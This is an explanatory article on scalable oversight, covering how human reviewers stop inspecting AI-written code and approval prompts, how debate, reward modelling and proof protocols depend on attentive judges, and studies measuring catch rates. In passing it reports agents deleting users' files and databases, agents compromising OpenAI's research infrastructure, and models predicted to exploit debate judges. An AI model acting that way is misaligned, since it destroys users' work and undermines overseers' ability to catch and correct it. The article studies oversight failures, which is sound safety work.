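# Scalable oversight when human overseers stop inspecting AI work

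## What overseeing AI work involves

Human oversight of AI means having a person, the overseer, check what an AI system does, with the power to correct it or stop it. When a system answers one question at a time, the overseer can read each answer. But many systems now produce far more than anyone can read, and few people could judge some of their work even with enough time. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for supervising systems when either problem keeps people from checking the work directly. Many of these methods still depend on a person looking at something before approving it. One way they fail is when an overseer who could judge the work, and has the authority to refuse it, approves it without looking.

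### Two definitions of scalable oversight

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain the problem. Ideally, its designers would train it on how happy a user would be with the office after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These signals track the real goal imperfectly, and a robot trained on them may learn to hide a mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues treated human judgement as a limited resource and asked how to make the best use of it.

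One answer from Amodei and colleagues was semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward, a score for how well it is doing. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is graded on all of them, so it has to learn which readily available signals predict the reward, and when they stop doing so. It may also request scores for the attempts that would teach it most. As a first experiment, they suggested revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts to see whether the system would still learn nearly as fast. They assumed supervision would be "reliable but sparse", meaning accurate but rare. The scheme therefore does not cover a supervisor who scores one attempt in ten without inspecting it.

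Six years later the emphasis had moved from the supervisor's time to their ability. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of what a task requires. No such systems existed to test, so they used sandwiching, a method Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The experimenters pick a task at which the model is better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result at the end.

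In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with results from four people on each of two tasks, and was meant only as a proof of concept. Its design also provided attentive participants, because sandwiching experiments by definition involve experts who "make a good-faith effort" to oversee the model and non-experts who want to get the task right.

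The term *scalable oversight* now covers both concerns. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, attributes the need for it to the high cost of having people evaluate AI behaviour frequently and to the complexity of that behaviour.

### Where a person checks the work

People check AI work at four points: before a single action, after a piece of work is finished, during training, and while a system is running. Most of the recent evidence comes from software development because of coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about such agents. They counted only systems that plan and act autonomously with tools, which excluded programs that only complete the line a developer is typing.

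An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse a single action before an agent takes it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to free some space on a full disk, and the agent shows the developer a command that would delete a folder. To answer properly, the developer has to know what is in the folder, and a mistaken approval may be impossible to undo. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention agents that deleted users' files, and one from the software company Replit that erased databases. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that an agent may need to take too many actions for a person to check, or take them too fast for a person to judge.

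*Reviewing finished code.* An agent assigned to fix a calendar that shows the wrong year edits six files and submits the edits as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes to be reviewed before they are merged into the project. A reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side and can comment, ask for changes or approve. Unlike an approval prompt, which covers one step, often without much context, a pull request covers the outcome of perhaps hundreds of steps, and the reviewer usually has to reconstruct why the agent took them.

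*Judging outputs during training.* The cleaning robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper and put aside a stray phone. Its designers can check this by occasionally asking the people in the office whether they have lost anything. If someone answers "no" without looking, the robot learns that binning phones is acceptable. For language models, Bowman and colleagues list labels, reward signals and written critiques as forms of judgement. A careless judgement during training can affect the system's later behaviour as well as let one bad item through.

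*Watching a running system.* The overseer monitors the system and stops it if necessary. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that supplied the software environments for training. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restored the service with significant new restrictions and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. Stopping a system at this scale is expensive, and whoever makes the decision needs good information to make it well.

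The 12 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed at a single company also did oversight work before the agent started, by configuring what it was allowed to do and planning the task with it. These steps don't check any of the agent's work, but they change how much is left to check.

### Approval and inspection

Approval is the recorded act of letting work or an action go ahead. Inspection is examining the work closely enough to find a fault if there is one. Organisations usually keep a record of approvals, which is easy to mistake for a record of inspections.

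A reviewer could open the pull request that fixes the calendar at ten o'clock, follow the changed function through all six files, try a date in a leap year, and approve at twenty past. The same reviewer could instead see that the automated tests had passed, answer email, and approve at twenty past. The project's history would show the same name, time and word, "approved", in both cases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured a common statistic for open-source AI projects, the review rate, which is the share of merged pull requests with at least one formal review by a person other than the author. Both reviews would count equally toward that rate.

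The reviewer had some reason to rely on the tests, since passing tests are evidence about whatever they cover. Some developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues even treated test results as guarantees that code was correct. But if no test covers leap years, an approval based on the tests adds no evidence that the code handles them correctly.

Approving a change without reading it does not catch faults, but it still establishes who is responsible for the change, and waiting for the approval gives other people time to object. Bodkin and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless".

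Disengagement is a lasting fall in inspection while approvals continue. A single skipped inspection is ordinary and does not count. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a broader version from the study of accidents called "practical drift", Scott Snook's term for the slow separation of what people do locally from what the written procedure requires. In AI oversight, the procedure requires a review, but overseers come to click approve without doing one.

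A little arithmetic makes the cost visible. Let *i* be the share of faulty items that the overseer inspects, and *d* the chance that an inspection finds the fault. If the overseer never refuses anything unread, then

catch rate = *i* × *d*

where the catch rate is the share of faulty items that the overseer stops. With invented numbers, an overseer who inspects 90% of faulty items and finds the fault in 70% of those catches 63% of them. If inspection falls to 10% and the overseer's skill stays the same, the catch rate falls to 7%. The number of approvals does not fall at all. It rises slightly, because the overseer now refuses less.

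### How much code AI now writes

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an investors' conference that the share at OpenAI was roughly 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous fall. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that this code was subject to engineers' approval.

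These numbers are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts merged code, Google counts new code, and Brockman was speaking off the cuff and added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing. More importantly, all three figures are shares of code that AI wrote, and none of the companies gives the share that a person read. The "approval" in Google's figure could describe what either of the two calendar reviewers did.

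The volume of code has grown along with the share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the count is still relevant to oversight because a reviewer has to read the lines whether or not they are productive. If engineers spent the same time reading as before, each line would get an eighth as much time.

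OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had still been below the humans'. At the August ratio, a researcher who spent the whole day watching agents could give about nineteen minutes to each hour of their running time.

The kind of work humans do is also changing. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's own measure of how far it has automated its research. Bodkin and colleagues quote the definition of "leads", in which the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. They point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve.

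Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An OpenAI researcher who posts on X under the pseudonym roon wrote there in 2026 that staff had no real choice but to have another copy of Astra, the company's model, read and use the first copy's output. roon described the change as recent, writing that "1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". Bodkin and colleagues quote both statements. Selsam was describing a personal habit and roon an impression of colleagues at the same company, so the statements show that the practice exists at a leading laboratory, but not how common it is, which only measurement can settle.

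Anthropic says its engineers now direct and review code rather than type it, and predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The prediction holds only if reviewers refuse to approve code they have not read. If they approve it anyway, development will continue at the same speed without human inspection.

### Work too hard to judge and work nobody opens

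Oversight can fail because the overseer examines the work but cannot tell whether it is right (low *d* in the arithmetic above), or because the overseer could tell but does not look (low *i*). The catch rate is equally poor in both cases, but the remedies differ. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, is meant to raise *d*, but it does not help if the judge picks a side without reading the arguments.

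One task in the trial by Bowman and colleagues shows how similar the two failures can look. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of around 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Most could have answered well with enough time, but the experimenters restricted it to imitate a lack of ability. The participants still wanted the right answer, so they used the assistant to compensate. An overseer who has half an hour but doesn't read the story would get a similar score unaided, and a better assistant would not necessarily help.

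For ordinary software, people not reading AI-written code seems to be a more immediate problem than people not being able to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output passes beyond expert understanding. Their timing is a forecast, but evidence from inside Anthropic fits the general claim. Anthropic counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it, and many of its staff believe that Claude's code is now about as good as human code by that standard. If they are right, engineers could understand most of the code that goes unread.

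Success rates do not yet support leaving AI-written code unread. Anthropic, using another Claude as the judge, found that Claude clearly succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks at the company that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. An intervention doesn't prove that anyone read the code, though. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the intervention rate does not distinguish a person who understood the code from one who saw that the output was wrong and asked for another try.

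The two failures can also make each other worse. Selsam wrote of researchers "losing the ability and the will" to take ownership of model-driven research, and the loss of will may well come first. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code. An overseer who stops reading the work for long enough may find that it has become too hard to judge when they go back to it.

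## Finding the steps that depend on human attention

The arithmetic in the previous section describes an overseer working alone. Most oversight arrangements combine people with automated tests, access limits and other checks, and the people who run them may not know which parts provide the protection. They can find out with a simple audit on paper, in which they assume each person is inattentive and record which protections remain.

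1. List every step at which a person acts. Include steps that take place before the system goes into use, such as rating its outputs for training.
2. Replace the person at each step with one who approves everything. Write down which faults something else would still stop.
3. Now let that person inspect one item in twenty, picked without regard to risk, and approve the other nineteen unread. Write down again what remains.

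A step is an *attention-dependent safeguard* if its protection disappears when the reviewer approves everything. The review of the calendar fix is such a safeguard against any leap-year fault that the tests don't cover. The catch rate of one in twenty is arbitrary, and rates measured for a team's own reviewers are better where they exist.

The list should also include people who appear only in a system's safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing such harm, so an AI would need equally good stealth. Six outside reviewers,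 working about a day a week for three months, found no formal threat modelling or case studies behind this premise. They also found counter-examples, including the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after one faulty code deployment that nobody had tried to hide. The audit gives a more direct reason to doubt the premise, because a harmful change needs no stealth if the overseers approve everything.

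### The chance that a fault gets through

Let *m* be the chance that the automated checks miss a fault, *q* the chance that a person inspects the item (written *i* in the previous section), and *d* the chance that inspection finds the fault. A fault gets through if the automated checks miss it and the person either does not inspect the item or inspects it and finds nothing:

*m* × [(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *d*)] = *m*(1 − *qd*)

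As an invented example, suppose the automated checks miss 20% of faults and a careful inspection finds 70% of the faults in the work it covers. The table shows how many of 10,000 faults get through and how two possible improvements would change that number.

| Share of items inspected | *m* = 0.2, *d* = 0.7 | Better help for the overseer (*d* = 0.9) | Better automated checks (*m* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
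| 90% | 740 | 380 | 370 |
| 5% | 1,930 | 1,910 | 965 |
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Better help and better automated checks are about equally useful when the overseer is attentive. If the overseer inspects one item in twenty, better help stops 20 more faults, while better automated checks stop 965 more. An organisation that chooses between them by testing attentive reviewers would see no reason to prefer either.

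The formula assumes that misses are independent, so that a person is as likely to inspect and find a fault the automated checks missed as any other fault. This often overestimates how many faults are caught, because a reviewer who sees that the tests passed may look less closely, and subtle faults tend to be hard for both tests and people to find. If inspection found only 30% of the faults that the tests miss, the attentive overseer in the table would let through 1,460 faults rather than 740. An auditor who can estimate *q* and *d* for the faults that tests miss should use those lower numbers.

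### Four methods with an inattentive person in them

The same audit works on proposed methods of scalable oversight. A method fails if nothing checks the work when the overseer approves everything. It degrades if something still stops some of the faults, and it only loses accuracy if the check keeps running without the overseer but slowly becomes less reliable.

*Debate.* Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers to a question, and each tries to expose errors in the other's case. A judge who could not have answered the question unaided reads the exchange and picks a winner. The researchers hoped that a false answer would be harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent looking for flaws. Developers can also reward the winner in training, though *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026)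 predicts that models will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

The judge in a debate may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of debate in which one debater, Alice, claims that a computation gives the answer 0 and writes down the result of every step. The other debater, Bob, either accepts this or points to one step as wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and compares Alice's result at that step with the two inputs it depends on. For a computation of about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to locate the step and 3 to check it. The whole guarantee depends on that one check, and the paper models the judge as a deterministic machine. A judge who skips the check and accepts Alice's answer will accept every false claim she makes.

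Ordinary debate fails when judges choose a side without reading, which is the equivalent of approving everything. A judge who chooses at random between two answers is right half the time. One who always chooses the AI system's first answer is right exactly as often as the system and catches none of its errors. A judge who reads one debate in twenty, is right in 70% of those, and guesses the rest is right only 51% of the time.

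In *recursive reward modelling*, people first rate a system's outputs on a task they can judge. Developers train a reward model to predict those ratings, then use its scores to train an AI system for the task. That system helps people judge outputs on a harder task, their new ratings train the next reward model, and the process repeats on still harder tasks.

Suppose the raters pay attention for two rounds and approve everything from the third. The first two reward models still reflect the raters' judgment, so they provide some protection on the easier tasks. The third learns to approve everything, and the systems trained on it then help with the fourth. The method degrades most on the hardest tasks, which were the reason for using it. If the raters were inattentive from the first round, none of the reward models would reflect their judgment. A rater who inspects one output in twenty supplies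 some real information, but mixes it with nineteen approvals given without inspection.

*AI-written critiques.* One model produces a piece of work, and the same model or another lists possible flaws. A person reads both and decides. Critiques can help people who read them find flaws they would otherwise have missed, as in work by William Saunders and colleagues cited in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026). This raises *d* in the formula.

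If the person approves everything, an advisory critique fails, however good it is. It might correctly identify the leap-year fault and go unread above the approve button. A critique that can block the work until someone resolves the objection acts as an automated check, which lowers *m*. With an inattentive person, it catches only what the critic can catch alone, provided that the person cannot dismiss objections with the same unthinking click.

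In *process supervision*, people judge how a model reached its answer as well as the answer itself. The model writes out a solution in steps, and people mark each step as right or wrong. Developers train a second model to predict these marks and use it to score each step of new solutions. A faulty step gets a low score even if the solution reaches the right answer.

Once the scoring model exists, it runs without the people who taught it, so nothing changes immediately if they stop paying attention. Its accuracy falls later, as the supervised model starts to produce solutions unlike the ones people marked and nobody marks the new ones properly. Process supervision therefore loses accuracy rather than failing completely, provided the original markers did their work. If a person must instead approve each step of a live system, there are simply more approvals to give, and the oversight fails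 when the person gives them without thinking.

### What human judges have achieved

Experiments on debate with human judges mostly measure *d*, because their designs keep *q* high. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) paid 400 people to judge debates about detective stories, with a minimum viewing time for each turn. The researchers excluded 31 who failed a question about the story or read faster than 400 words per minute. The remaining 369 had shown some sign of reading, but rhetorical tricks such as needless jargon and padding still shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, so attention alone did not make the judges reliable.

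Other results are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debates on unfamiliar scientific topics raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again brought no gain. The starting figure was low partly because about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic, and the final figure is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to keep the judges' attention.

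Both studies compared debate with an adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This keeps the experiment clean but handicaps the adviser, since a judge who simply trusts it scores 50%. In practice, an overseer usually sees the answer the system chose and knows that the system is right more often than not. Researchers call this *open consultancy*. It is a much harder baseline for debate to beat, and overseers are most tempted to approve without looking under this arrangement.

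Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested it in two studies. In the first, 192 participants recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They made a first guess, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, much like a one-round debate.

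Participants spent a median of about seven minutes per question and were right 71% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who had seen both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant gain in overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong.

In the second study, Recchia and colleagues tried to help people do better. They hired 106 freelancers, after trying them out on a smaller version of the task, to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants saw answers and reasoning from the stronger GPT-4, whose answers were again right 75% of the time. They then researched online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The guided group scored 73% and the unguided group 74%. A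 separate group of ten who did the research without any AI answer scored 73%.

Most worryingly, participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answer after looking things up, even when the answer was wrong. Those in the second wave had been offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people raised their confidence whenever they found support for any part of the model's argument. This kind of confirmation bias lowers *d* even when people try just as hard. The guidance may also have been partly at fault, since experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help.

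Checking answers can be worthwhile even when it lowers the overseer's total score. In the first study, someone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 75% and beaten the average participant, but would have caught none of the model's errors. The actual participants corrected 72 of the 192 wrong answers, though in 20 of those cases the model had itself produced an argument for the right answer during the conversation. They scored lower because they also overturned roughly 100 of the 576 right answers. Whether the corrections justify the false alarms depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a false alarm. If an agent might delete files, accepting some false alarms to catch more faults could be well worthwhile.

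The studies also cast doubt on an earlier success, the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant did better than the assistant alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the factual questions and found that participants were less likely to be right when they questioned the assistant for more than one turn. Participants may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. That strategy involves little inspection and works only while people know things the model does not.

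Help from an AI system can reduce the number of its errors that people catch. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was safe, and took the most common answer of three raters. On items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, unassisted raters were right 36.7% of the time. When Sonnet offered them three candidate answers with short reasons, this fell to 20.6%. Google's Gemini instead split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. With this help, raters' accuracy on items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

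Raters with either kind of help did better on items the model got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, which cannot prove that the help caused the drop on items the model got wrong. Neither kind of help was a critique, but splitting up the task resembles the assistance that recursive reward modelling relies on. On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so the raters were mostly reviewing its answers. Their mistakes overlapped more with the model's, and *m*(1 − *qd*) is too optimistic when that happens.

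### A proof protocol that allows for human error

The protocol that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026 includes a term for a judge who makes a mistake, which most formal work on debate leaves out. It adapts the *interactive proof* from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Here the prover is an AI system and the verifier is a person with limited time.

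The AI system makes a claim, which stays fixed throughout. In each round, the person chooses something to check, the system supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim. Each passed check adds a set amount of evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the total reaches a threshold chosen in advance. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim.

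The amount of evidence depends on two numbers. Let *e* be the chance that a check, done properly, exposes a false claim, and let *c* be a lower bound on the chance that the person does it properly. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most

1 − *ce*

This bound has the same form as the human part of *m*(1 − *qd*). The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by the bound. To keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below 5%, the person waits until the evidence reaches 20. The guarantee holds however the AI system behaves, as long as *c* and *e* are correct.

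In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a person checks the product of two large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying them again by hand would be slow and error-prone, so the person picks a random list of numbers and does two shorter calculations that must agree if the product is right. If the product is wrong, the results disagree at least half the time, so *e* is one half. With *c* at about 0.99, requiring five passed checks reduces the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 3.3%.

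If an inattentive person does one check in twenty and records "pass" for the rest, a false product has a 97.5% chance of surviving each round and an 88% chance of surviving all five. The evidence total looks the same as before, because it relies on the stated value of *c*. If the person passes everything, every false product gets through, with no visible sign that the protocol has failed.

The designers could in principle set *c* to 0.05. Each pass would then count for much less, and the person would need 119 of them, about six of which would be real checks. The bound on false acceptance would hold again, but the guarantee that the protocol accepts true claims would become worthless, because it allows for the possibility that any badly executed check rejects a true claim. At *c* = 0, a pass would count for nothing and the person could never accept any claim.

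However, people who disengage don't keep checking at a low but dependable rate. The bound on human error must hold at every point the review could reach and however the AI system behaves, even if it gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. Designers have to set the bound's value before the review starts, and a success rate averaged over people or rounds is not evidence that the bound holds. The bound is especially implausible in long reviews. For a conference schedule with 100 requirements, Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who does 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 passes. After 299 passes, the organiser has every reason to expect another, and the bound must hold for that check too.

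No experiment has shown that people can meet the condition, even when they try. Zhang and colleagues used a second AI model in place of the person in their simulations. If the person is disengaged, the bound cannot hold at any useful value unless something other than their diligence ensures the check happens. For instance, software could do the matrix comparison and record the result. That check would then no longer involve the person and would count towards *m*.

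## Measuring whether approval prompts are read

Companies that make coding agents can count how often people approve an action, but they cannot see whether anyone read the request first. Evidence about *q* (the chance that a person inspects an item) for approval prompts comes from usage records, surveys and a few experiments.

### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action by default, though they could switch to full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until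 it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight", and requiring human approval of every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. That may be right, since someone who watches an agent attentively could easily be a better overseer than someone who clicks through its prompts. But a person watching can only stop an action that is still in progress, and a deletion may finish before they react.

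The reasons people interrupted the agent only partly fit this interpretation. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other listed reasons were that the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. None of the listed reasons was that the user had spotted a dangerous action, although the list is not exhaustive and some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

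The trends have other possible explanations, several of which Anthropic acknowledges. Some people may have switched off a default they never wanted. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions no matter how closely they watch. The figures also come from a single product used mostly for software, where results are unusually easy to test. The auto-approval data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

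*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives some reason to doubt that people who delegate more compensate in other ways. It compared how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 activities with how they handled seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and the use of safeguards showed a reliable link. The survey relied on self-reports and measured autonomy rather than experience. It doesn't rule out attentive watching, which 57% of respondents said they did.

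### Approved prompts, rejected plans and standing permissions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work.

Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. The contrast also shows that users will say no to Claude when they have a reason. But people could read plans and prompts with equal care and still reject plans far more often, because a plan involves design choices on which sensible people disagree, while a prompt may cover only listing the files in a folder.

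Settings are stronger evidence, because a standing permission removes the prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude run some kind of shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, without asking. Some of these rules are narrow and allow only a code formatter, for example. Others allow any command that starts with "python", which effectively lets the agent run any program it can write. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules of the "python" kind. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, but even if they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter of users had effectively given up approving shell commands. Also, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

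The habit extends beyond Anthropic's customers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) found that "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff let its coding agent, Codex, run every command beginning with "python". Actions covered by such a rule never produce a prompt, so they are missing from any approval rate, and nobody inspects them before they run.

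*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. The study shows that auto-approval can contribute to harm, but not how often it does, because it looked only at cases where something had gone wrong.

Many developers admit to approving requests without reading them properly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share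 was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A team therefore cannot assume that its careful code reviewers also read approval prompts.

### Why an approval rate reveals so little

When dangerous prompts are rare, an overseer's approval rate reveals little about whether they read the prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, an overseer who reads every prompt and refuses all the dangerous ones and no others will approve 99.9% of requests, while one who approves everything without reading will approve 100%.

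Real overseers also refuse safe requests, for instance because the agent has misunderstood the task. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of safe requests that the overseer refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*

When *p* is very small, *f* determines almost the whole result. The table shows four imaginary overseers who each answer 10,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous.

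| Overseer | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, refuses only danger | 10 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Stops all danger, often redirects the agent | 10 | 290 | 97% | 100% |
| Often redirects the agent, misses all danger | 0 | 300 | 97% | 0% |

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code fits either of the last two rows. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, at least 29 of every 30 refusals must have been of safe requests, so the approval rate could change a lot while the catch rate stayed the same.

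An effective check can also approve nearly everything, so a high approval rate alone does not show inattention. Trębacz and colleagues describe a separate AI agent that reviews Codex's riskier requests in place of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to this reviewer, which examined every one and approved 713, or 99%. That is a higher approval rate than that of Claude Code users. In separate tests on artificial cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, the reviewer refused 90%.

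### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests were dangerous. To make this possible, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured.

Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could happen, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, its automated check in which a second model judges an action before it runs.

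The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 (89%). Both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110. The check blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it would have allowed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
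| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%). The automated check alone would have stopped 89.0%, so these testers would have added almost no protection.

Testers were also less likely to refuse the commands that the check missed, where their review mattered most. They refused 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked. If testers' misses had been independent of the check's, as the formula *m*(1 − *qd*) assumes, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the check, rather than 6. The numbers are small, and Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

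Testers stopped about 17% of clearly dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The later rate is close to that of ordinary Claude Code users, who refuse 3% of all their prompts, most of which are probably harmless.

Research on vigilance and habituation would predict such a decline, but it may have another cause. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized how late in the session each tester saw the dangerous command. If it did not, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

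### How far to trust the result

With 1,053 people, sampling error puts the catch rate between roughly 11.5% and 15.7%. This is a minor concern compared with whether paid testers in an artificial environment behave like developers at work.

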